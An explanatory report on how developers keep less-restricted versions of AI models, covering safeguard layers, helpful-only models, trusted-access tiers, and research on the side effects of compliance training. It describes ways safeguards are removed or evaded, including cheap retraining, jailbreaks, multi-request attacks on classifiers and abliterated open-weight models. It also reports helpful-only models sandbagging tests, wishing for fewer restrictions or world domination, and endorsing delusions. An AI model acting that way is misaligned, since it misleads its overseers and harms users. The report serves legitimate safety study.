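# Public AI models and the less restricted versions held by developers and governments

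## Where a model's restrictions sit, and three ways versions can differ

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell access to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The public version declines some requests, such as requests for help breaking into a network, but it is rarely the only version. Developers keep some versions for their own research and give others to government testers or to customers whose identity they have checked. They also often use a new model in their own work before anyone outside can, a practice called internal deployment. People who ask whether a company or a government has "unrestricted" AI may mean any of these, and the answer depends on where the restrictions are.

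A model, strictly speaking, is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the program turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters. Customers use the system. Safeguards, meaning anything that limits what a model will do for a user, can be in the weights or in the system around them. Two products with the same weights therefore use the same model, even if they behave differently.

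### The layers, from training to contract

Development begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on a vast body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model, which has most of the knowledge that later versions draw on but hasn't been taught to refuse anything. At this stage, developers can restrict the model only by leaving material out of the data. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can remove examples of dangerous knowledge so that the model never learns them. No setting can lift this restriction, so someone has to supply the missing material, either by training the model further, which changes its weights, or by including documents in its input, which leaves them unchanged.

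Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then rewards it for producing more of them. The part of this process that covers requests the model should decline is called refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two methods used at OpenAI. In the older one, the model learned to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse. When o3, which was trained this way, was given two requests for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic igniter at a distance, it answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the blunter one. The newer method, used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. One grader gives it a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale, and the reward is the product *h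 · s*. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to give the general part of an answer and withhold the operational detail, a restriction that users may not notice.

Removing refusal training requires training the model again, which changes its weights. Only the developer can do this to a closed model, or a customer to whom the developer sells fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). Anyone can do it to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects older experiments on this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Users can also get past refusal training without changing the weights by using a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model fails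 to decline it. Sometimes they hardly need one. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives a violation rate of about zero for harmful requests in chat, but 30% on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious multi-step tasks.

The system prompt is text that the company, or a business building on its model, places ahead of the user's conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and no message may override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or change them. Below them are the instructions of developers (here, businesses that use the model in their own products), then those of users, then guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI can thus lift a system rule for one product by editing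 a message, without changing the weights, whereas removing a root rule that the model has learned takes retraining. The ranking describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match it. System prompts can also encourage misuse. xAI found that Grok 4.20, which follows system prompts better than Grok 4 did, went along with misuse in 32% of audit scenarios where the system prompt encouraged it, against 16% for the older model. OpenAI also acknowledges that businesses using its models may not know what its system messages contain, or that there are any, so two customers could be using the same weights under different hidden instructions.

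Classifiers are separate AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block what they flag. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If business customers connect their own software to the model, flagged requests are simply blocked unless the customer has set up a fallback. Only the developer can switch a classifier off, for everyone or for chosen accounts, and doing so doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted partners as Claude Mythos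 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Fallbacks make it harder for outsiders to judge what the main model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskier requests, so users see a weak answer where the model they chose might have given a strong one.

Account permissions determine which of these settings apply to each user. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a version with some safeguards lifted. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* help page, the company's programme for security work had three tiers at the end of November 2026: Standard, Daybreak Blue, and Daybreak Red, for which only organisations can apply. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Red is required to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. After approval, an administrator must enable the access, and someone must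 then turn it on for the specific request. An engineer can therefore be refused by a model and then get an answer from the same model once the access is on. For the general models, OpenAI has described the change mainly as fewer refusals by classifiers, which requires no new weights. Red users can also get access to separately trained "Cyber" models, which do have different weights.

The outermost layer, contract and usage policy, binds people rather than the model. Daybreak customers, for example, must accept a policy against cyber abuse and may test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test. Such terms give a company grounds to act if it notices a violation, but they do not stop the model from answering. The need to notice violations is one reason Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models. A company can also agree with a customer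 to waive or rewrite a clause without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly explains that the specification covers the model and not the whole product, which has usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as further layers. A report that a customer has a model "without safeguards" may therefore mean that only one layer is missing.

### Permission, ability and time

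Versions differ in permission when one will do things that another declines, though both are able to. They differ in ability when one can do things that the other cannot, whatever safeguards are applied. A difference in time means one group has a model weeks or months before another.

Some developers already measure what a model can do without its restrictions. xAI reports Grok 4.20's biology, chemistry and hacking scores from before it applied safeguards. The model's 53% success rate on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, therefore measures its ability, not how many of those exercises the public product would help with. Similarly, Toh and Jain want regulators to decide how capable a system may become separately from who may have a given capability.

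Two versions with the same weights can differ in ability as well as permission, so comparing weights is an imperfect way to tell which kind of difference is at issue. Bengio and colleagues report large gains from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it has seen sophisticated software harnesses draw stronger cyber abilities out of existing models in this way. An agency that runs a public model with better tools and a larger computing budget may therefore get results that no ordinary subscriber can.

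A version with new weights may have little new ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4-Cyber, has a similar name, but OpenAI both made it less likely to refuse and gave it new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code.

A difference in time can also be hard to tell from a difference in permission. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Nearly three months later, at the end of November, Blue approval lowered refusals on Astra only for users in organisations that also had Red. Other Blue users still lacked the access OpenAI had said would follow, so for them the difference was one of permission.

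### One request, four versions

Suppose a security engineer has patched her company's servers against a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software. To analyse the flaw and confirm that the patch is effective, she needs a working attack to try against it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's models responded to almost exactly this request. The public GPT-5.5 either triggers a warning or declines to write the attack, and offers defensive aids such as a version scanner instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the attack code, a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on, and the documentation.

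That is a difference in permission, and a partial one. When the next request was to run a command on a live server by means of the attack, the trusted-access version declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and, in a local trial, took over a test service. (OpenAI chose these examples, and they are single responses, so they illustrate the tiers better than they measure them.)

A helpful-only model is one its developer has trained to comply with every request, usually for internal testing and research. A helpful-only GPT-5.5 would presumably attempt both tasks. This training has side effects, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model better at hacking. If the flaw were too subtle for GPT-5.5 to exploit, the helpful-only version would attempt the exploit but fail.

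Suppose the engineer now gets a stronger model that its developer has not released, such as GPT-6 Astra in the weeks before its launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" on the company's scale for dangerous abilities because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It might well find an unpublished flaw in her servers. But OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, so it might refuse to write the same attack code that the older model wrote for her under trusted access. Someone who says that an intelligence agency has an unrestricted and more powerful model is therefore making two separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

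### Grades of evidence

Few of the relevant facts can be checked directly, so it helps to sort the evidence by how each source learned of them.

The holder of a model knows the most about it and has the most reason to word statements about it carefully. Its statements are more credible when they are specific, and when they are admissions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, says that it is for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. This is good evidence that such models exist, but little evidence of what they will do.

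A report by an outside tester with access to the model is worth more than the developer's own account, because a second party has examined the model. The main outside testers of frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, and private evaluators. Readers still need to know which version was tested and who is reporting the result. xAI gave its outside testers an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, while most of the results it published describe the final version. Anthropic has written that UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a single method that would defeat its safeguards across many requests, but this is Anthropic's account until the institute publishes its own.

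Journalism from unnamed sources ranks lower. A careful reporter may have several good sources, but the reader cannot tell how close they were to the model, and an official who knows that a special version exists may not know whether its weights differ from the public version's. News stories that relay a company's announcement do not belong in this grade. Axios and Anthropic both state that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but they count as one piece of evidence because Axios is relaying Anthropic's announcement.

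Inferences vary the most in reliability. One of the safest is that any developer that pretrains a model from scratch and then trains it to refuse has held, at least for a while, a version without refusal training. Inferring the abilities of an agency's models from its budget or secrecy is far less reliable.

Secrecy tempts people in both directions: some take an agency's silence as a sign that it has something to hide, others as a sign that there is nothing there. Bayes' rule shows why neither gets far. The odds that the agency has a special model, once one has observed its silence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

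P(silence | it has the model) / P(silence | it does not).

A body that almost never discusses its tools is very likely to stay silent whether or not it has such a model. If the probability of silence is 0.99 with the model and 0.97 without it (both invented figures), someone who began with a 20% belief that the body has the model ends with 20.3%. Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from a developer that normally publishes a system card for each new model. If the developer would stay quiet 30% of the time when it had such a model and 95% of the time when it had none, the same 20% falls to about 7%. The 30% is a guess, and it should probably be much higher for models used only inside a company. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know particularly little about such systems, and note that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. That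 motive would keep companies quiet about ordinary models as well as remarkable ones.

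## Models that developers train not to refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI state in their system cards that they keep versions of their models that comply with requests the public versions decline. These statements are usually a sentence or two about testing methods, and readers can easily miss them because some of the cards are two hundred pages long.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, gives one of the fuller accounts of such models. Anthropic saved copies of the model, or snapshots, during training and tested several of them for catastrophic risks. Some had gone through broad safety training. Others were helpful-only models, which Anthropic defines as ones "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". Anthropic therefore had at least two unrestricted versions of Opus 4.6, which may have differed in ability. It found that some snapshots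 did better at biology and chemistry, and others at hacking or at working unsupervised. Its final assessment used the highest score from any snapshot, so some of the published figures for what Opus 4.6 can do may describe a version that no customer has used.

The practice has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, mentions a helpful-only version without any safeguards, and adds that outside evaluators may receive a model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. The helpful-only version is separate from Mythos 5.1, which refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. Anthropic nevertheless loosely describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having "no safeguards".

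OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly explains that the company deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of the areas its hardest biology tests cover, and that it reports results from a helpful-only version for those areas. OpenAI had such versions well before Astra. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper by the company's researchers, describes a helpful-only GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations. The side effects they found in it are discussed below.

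xAI's wording is harder to interpret. In xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, the company reports that it tested the model's abilities without its production safeguards and gave outside evaluators an "unrestricted configuration". That could mean different weights, or it could mean the ordinary weights with the system prompt and filters switched off. One result suggests the ordinary weights, at least in biology. xAI ran its biology tests without production safeguards unless it noted otherwise, and in one of them, on dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), Grok 4.6 still declined 90.7% of the most serious requests. If the default held for that test, the refusals came from the weights, and xAI was testing the public model with its outer layers off.

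The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes putting biology and chemistry questions to several versions of the model during development, but does not specify whether any of them lacked refusal training. That report is a year old, and the company's practice may have changed. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines Meta's published safety report on its Muse Spark model, but the existence of a safety report does not show that Meta keeps a helpful-only version. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, disclosed the least, at least as of mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, records no published biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek R1, so DeepSeek had no occasion to say which version it tested.

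All these developers have presumably held base models, but a base model mostly continues text and needs further training before it reliably follows instructions. A developer with a base model therefore does not necessarily have a helpful-only assistant. There is firm evidence of such assistants at two companies, with xAI a possible third.

### What developers use them for

Developers use these models mainly to test for dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to answer questions about weapons, its low score is weak evidence that it couldn't answer them. For example, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run an influence campaign in Anthropic's tests, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether it was able to. Anthropic then tested the helpful-only version and found it well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range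 that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

Developers also need to know whether a model is holding back during these tests. The Opus 4.6 card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check on 1,000 test transcripts from the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and half-hearted help. The inclusion of the helpful-only snapshot suggests that Anthropic did not assume it would cooperate fully, and later research supports that caution.

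Red-teamers try to get harmful results out of a model. When experts do this by hand, a helpful-only version lets them spend their time on the science rather than on getting past refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested such a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls it "railfree". Specialists in virology and molecular biology questioned the model and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though its judgement was limited enough that people still had to direct the work. Some red-teaming is automated. OpenAI uses attacker models such as GPT-Red to write jailbreaks against its other models, and a model trained to decline such requests would do this badly.

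Helpful-only models are also useful for training classifiers. To recognise dangerous answers, a classifier must learn from many examples of them, along with harmless answers on the same subjects. A model trained to refuse won't readily write the dangerous examples, but a helpful-only model can write as many as the developer needs, at any level of detail, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real misuse to collect them.

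Little is public about which employees may use these versions. Anthropic names the teams that assess dangerous abilities, including its biology, cyber and "Takeoff Intel" teams, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team that criticises their findings. These teams presumably work with helpful-only snapshots, but the list doesn't show who has permission to use them. Access isn't limited to these teams, because researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which funds safety research, have experimented on helpful-only versions of three Claude models.

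OpenAI describes its controls in more detail, but for GPT-6 Astra as a whole rather than for the helpful-only version. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints (snapshots of the model) and limits access to them. Whenever an Astra model uses tools inside the company, a monitoring system reads everything it does, including its written reasoning, and can page staff who have the power to stop the work. OpenAI also paused internal projects that did not meet these rules until they did. The same controls should apply to a helpful-only Astra, since it is an Astra model. It is unclear from these documents whether an ordinary engineer at either company could open a helpful-only model and ask it anything.

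### A bioweapons-planning trial with the safeguards off

Anthropic's best-known use of unrestricted models was a trial in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute lists the trial as a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial", one of more than ten biological and chemical evaluations that Anthropic published for Opus 4. Uplift means how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

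Anthropic divided participants into groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, either Sonnet 4 or the stronger Opus 4. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the control group averaged about 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift, or the ratio of a group's score to the control group's, was about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for stronger protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard.

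No group in this trial used the public version of Claude with its safeguards on. The trial therefore measured how much an unrestricted model helps people who already have internet access, not how much more it helps them than the public version would. The two would be equal only if the public version gave no help at all, and a model that refuses the central question may still explain much of the background. Both Claude groups used models with their safeguards off, so the gap between 42% and 63% reflects a difference in the models' ability. But each group had only eight to ten people, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have moved either average a lot. The trial also scored written plans, not the ability to carry them out.

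### Whether refusal training removes ability

Refusal training could remove knowledge from a model, which would make a helpful-only version more capable than the refusal-trained one, or it could change only which requests the model answers, leaving the two with nearly the same abilities. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports results for both versions on the same biology tests, and all the tests in the table below come from it.

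| Test | Release version | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (R², higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells of various mammals (composite score, higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (penalty for wrong forecasts, lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
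| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did slightly worse than the release version on one test and slightly better on two, and both scored zero on the last. None of these differences brings the helpful-only version near the warning level. Refusal training therefore seems to have reduced Astra's ability on these tasks little, if at all. But the tasks involve predicting laboratory data, and the release version seems to have attempted them normally, so refusals had little chance to lower its scores.

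On questions that sound more dangerous, refusals matter a great deal. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in making a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% that OpenAI takes as the expert level. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. On 60 questions this corresponds to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasions, and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio handles refusals differently, by leaving the refused questions out. With *c* correct answers and *r* refusals out of *n* questions, the three ways of scoring are:

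unadjusted: c / n = 38 / 60 = 63%

refusals left out: c / (n − r) = 38 / 44 = 86%

refusals counted as correct: (c + r) / n = 54 / 60 = 90%

OpenAI's adjustment gives an upper limit because it counts all 16 refused questions as correct, and the model would very likely have missed some. The SecureBio method assumes that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. That estimate may be too high or too low, because the questions Astra refuses are probably not a random selection. Only a version that attempts the 16 questions can show which estimate is closer. Whether Astra scores above or below the expert level depends entirely on how one treats its refusals, and the unadjusted figure reflects those refusals more than its knowledge of biology.

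SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol has the sharpest contrast between two versions. In one task, the model has to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders. OpenAI had turned off its outer filters for the test, but the version it intended to launch still refused outright, so the refusal came from the weights. The railfree version of the same checkpoint set a record on the task, getting past one commercial screening system in most attempts, although its method was already known and would be awkward to carry out. Training a model to comply does not teach it molecular biology, so the launch version must have had the knowledge too.

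Outsiders can compare few such versions of closed models, and the developer decides which comparisons to publish. With open-weight models, researchers can make both versions themselves. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, compares five of Meta's Llama 3 models with versions whose safeguards were removed by each of two methods. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

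They took two main measurements. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous biology requests that it goes along with. They multiplied the two to get what they call effective dangerous capability, on the reasoning that a model is dangerous only if it both knows the answer and will give it. The "safety gap" is the difference in this product before and after the removal:

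gap = (accuracy × compliance) after − (accuracy × compliance) before

Compliance rose sharply once the safeguards were removed. Accuracy did not collapse, and the larger models scored about the same as before or slightly higher. Because larger models were also more accurate to begin with, the gap between the versions with and without safeguards widened with size. As a hypothetical example, suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in every model and leaves accuracy unchanged. A small model with 40% accuracy then has a gap of 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, while a large model with 80% accuracy has a gap of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

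The direction of the gap deserves more weight than its size. The questions offer four choices, so a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of them right, and with the same change in compliance it would show a gap of 0.20. The compliance and accuracy figures that are multiplied together also come from different sets of questions, and a model might be able to choose the right option from a list without being able to write a correct and complete answer. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their datasets are small and that they tried only two methods of removal. These weaknesses cast more doubt on how dangerous the unrestricted models are in practice than on the finding that the models kept their knowledge after the refusals were removed.

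Refusal training changes whether a model will answer hazardous requests but leaves its ability to answer them mostly unchanged. Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data limits that ability, so a helpful-only version of a model that never learned the material would comply but give wrong answers.

### Unrestricted open-weight models

FAR.AI did not need Meta's cooperation for its experiments, and people who don't want to remove a model's safeguards themselves can download a version that someone else has made. Jinx, for example, is a public helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Insiders therefore have no lasting advantage over the public in which requests these models will answer.

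Some companies now sell such versions as a service, so customers don't have to run the models themselves. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports on Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its newest product is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with most of the refusals removed. The startup recommends it for offensive hacking and for testing other AI systems. Abliteration now chooses the restrictions, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the model will not write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

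Some of the demand for these models comes from people doing ordinary work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Abliteration seems to be trying to attract those users. Critics think this response is disproportionate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The US government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts open-source ones, so it would not have covered Abliteration's product.

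Abliteration also claims that it removes only the refusals and that the reasoning, coding and other strengths of GLM-5.3 "carry over unchanged". The Llama results make it plausible that the model keeps its abilities, but tests of other helpful-only models count against the claim that nothing except the refusals changes.

### What else changes when a model learns to comply

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gave the first public hint that helpful-only training might make a model behave badly in other ways. The paper is mainly about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. It also reports something similar in the helpful-only GPT-4o, which sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The researchers thought this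 probably came from the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless text written by people made the behaviour worse.

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a similar training scheme for AI safety research, made the first careful study of the question. They tested five helpful-only models: Jinx; a version of the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals suppressed; and Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All five had problems, though the problems differed between models.

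Helpful-only models are meant to comply with every request, but some still refused. The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 often declined harmful requests, and that of Opus 4.5 occasionally did. A developer that assumes its helpful-only model never refuses may mistake a refusal during testing for a lack of ability.

Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also often wrote, when the researchers asked about a harmful response the models had just given, that it had been inappropriate and that they should not have given it. This is odd behaviour for a model with no objection to such requests. The researchers think the training changed the models' first replies without giving them a consistent new character, so a follow-up question brought back the old character.

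Emergent misalignment was worst in Jinx. In answer to open questions unrelated to harmful requests, it suggested dangerous or criminal acts, wrote that it wished for world domination, and occasionally cited nonexistent instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed a much milder and rarer form, expressing a wish for fewer restrictions or filters so that it could serve users better. Compliance training might lead to this preference, since a model that learns to treat every refusal as a mistake may come to treat every limit as one. Although the preference sounds mild, the researchers consider it very dangerous in a highly capable model.

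Most of the models also helped with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts. An operator therefore could not use a system prompt to restore their safeguards. Most of the models, including the helpful-only Opus 4.5, also went along with users who described delusions. They had apparently learned a broader rule than "do not refuse", closer to "do not contradict the user".

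The helpful-only Opus 4.5, which Anthropic built, was also more prone than the ordinary version to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This matters because the main use of a helpful-only model is to measure what a model can do. The researchers set their models easy arithmetic after giving them information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and declined to underperform. The helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy and gave wrong answers much more often. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less.

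The modified Qwen is the clearest example of how a model that no longer refuses can still be censored. Alibaba's models avoid subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, either by refusing or by giving the party's view. On a set of questions about such subjects, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of the time and gave the party's view 72.5% of the time. The modified version never refused, but it gave the party's view 96.5% of the time. With refusals removed, the model gave the answers it had learned to give in their place, so a customer who bought it as an uncensored model would have received more propaganda than from the original.

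#### What causes the side effects

These five models came from different makers who have not published their methods, so the researchers also trained their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models simply to comply with harmful requests. Most of the same faults appeared, including expressions of regret, flattery, poor steerability and some misalignment, which generally grew as the training went on. When the researchers instead used the same amount of harmless training material, the models still refused harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment. The faults therefore come from the content of compliance training rather than from further training in itself.

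Starting from a base model did not avoid the problem. When researchers trained several open base models only on harmless mathematics, the models learned to follow instructions in general, but some still refused many harmful requests, even though no one had deliberately taught them to in that training. A likely source is recent pretraining data, which contains a great deal of text by and about AI assistants. Compliance training then often produced more misalignment in base models than in models that had already gone through safety training. These results complicate the idea that a developer could get a neutral, unrestricted model by leaving out safety training.

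#### What character training repaired

If shallow training for compliance leaves a model without a coherent character, giving it one might help. The researchers wrote a constitution describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should think and act, and trained models to answer questions in keeping with it. In a fuller version of the method, they also trained the models on many synthetic documents based on the constitution.

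The models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment and seldom disowned their answers. They were also more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen models became less censored. The researchers also tested for hidden misalignment that a trigger might bring out, and found only a small increase after harmful exchanges.

The models still often endorsed users' delusions, even though the researchers had trained against it. Those trained on synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than the ordinary models, sometimes inventing a goal, such as being deployed, when the researchers had given them none. Misalignment rose again when the models could not reason before answering. The models were also less warm. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, the ordinary Haiku expressed sympathy before answering, but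 the helpful-only version did not. A system prompt that asked for compassion restored some of the warmth. Much of the models' improvement came from specifying each behaviour separately, including obedience to system prompts and openness about China, so developers should not expect a model to learn a behaviour they forget to specify.

#### Why the difference matters

A helpful-only version is a close but imperfect guide to what the public model could do if it did not refuse. It has the same or nearly the same knowledge, but leftover refusals and sandbagging can lower its scores, and the extra training can shift them a little in either direction. Developers partly correct for this when they take the best result from several versions, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI did with some of Astra's biology tests. But taking the best result can overstate ability. If three versions are equally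 able and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. This errs on the side of caution in a safety assessment, but it inflates estimates of how much ability refusals conceal.

A helpful-only version is a much less reliable guide to how the public model would behave without its refusals. The public model would still have its judgement, its warmth towards users and its readiness to tell them when they are wrong, but compliance training tends to damage these traits along with the refusals. That may not matter much in a laboratory test, but it matters more when developers give such models real work. One job the researchers have in mind is training new models with different values, which an ordinary model might resist. A helpful-only model will not resist on ethical grounds, but it may have picked up a preference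 for fewer restrictions, and it would be helping to decide what the new models learn.

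## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also loosen a model's restrictions without retraining it, by changing the classifiers around it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, which it released the same day to a small group of vetted partners that defend widely used software and infrastructure. In the system card, Anthropic calls them two configurations of one model with the same weights. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, through which they already had Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

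Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, but it is easy to believe because the two score nearly alike on ordinary tasks. Anthropic has also published more about the differences between them than any developer has about a comparable pair.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain its abilities cheaply. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had found large-scale attempts to distil Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. A rival that distilled Fable could release a model with much of its ability and no safeguards, so this classifier protects the other restrictions as well as Anthropic's business.

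The cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small detector that needs little compute and monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of abusive exchanges and on attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long autonomous tasks because it expects these to matter most for widespread abuse.

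In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers in place of Fable, and the user sees a notice. Some attackers evade such a check by spreading an attack over many requests that each look harmless. To find these attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on both products for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. It has promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

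The biology and chemistry classifiers were the broadest. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 at launch handed off most requests in either field. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

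### Where the two products perform alike

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the remaining sessions, users run the same weights as Mythos customers without the safeguards intervening, so performance should be the same. The system card's scores mostly support this.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software projects) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
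| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
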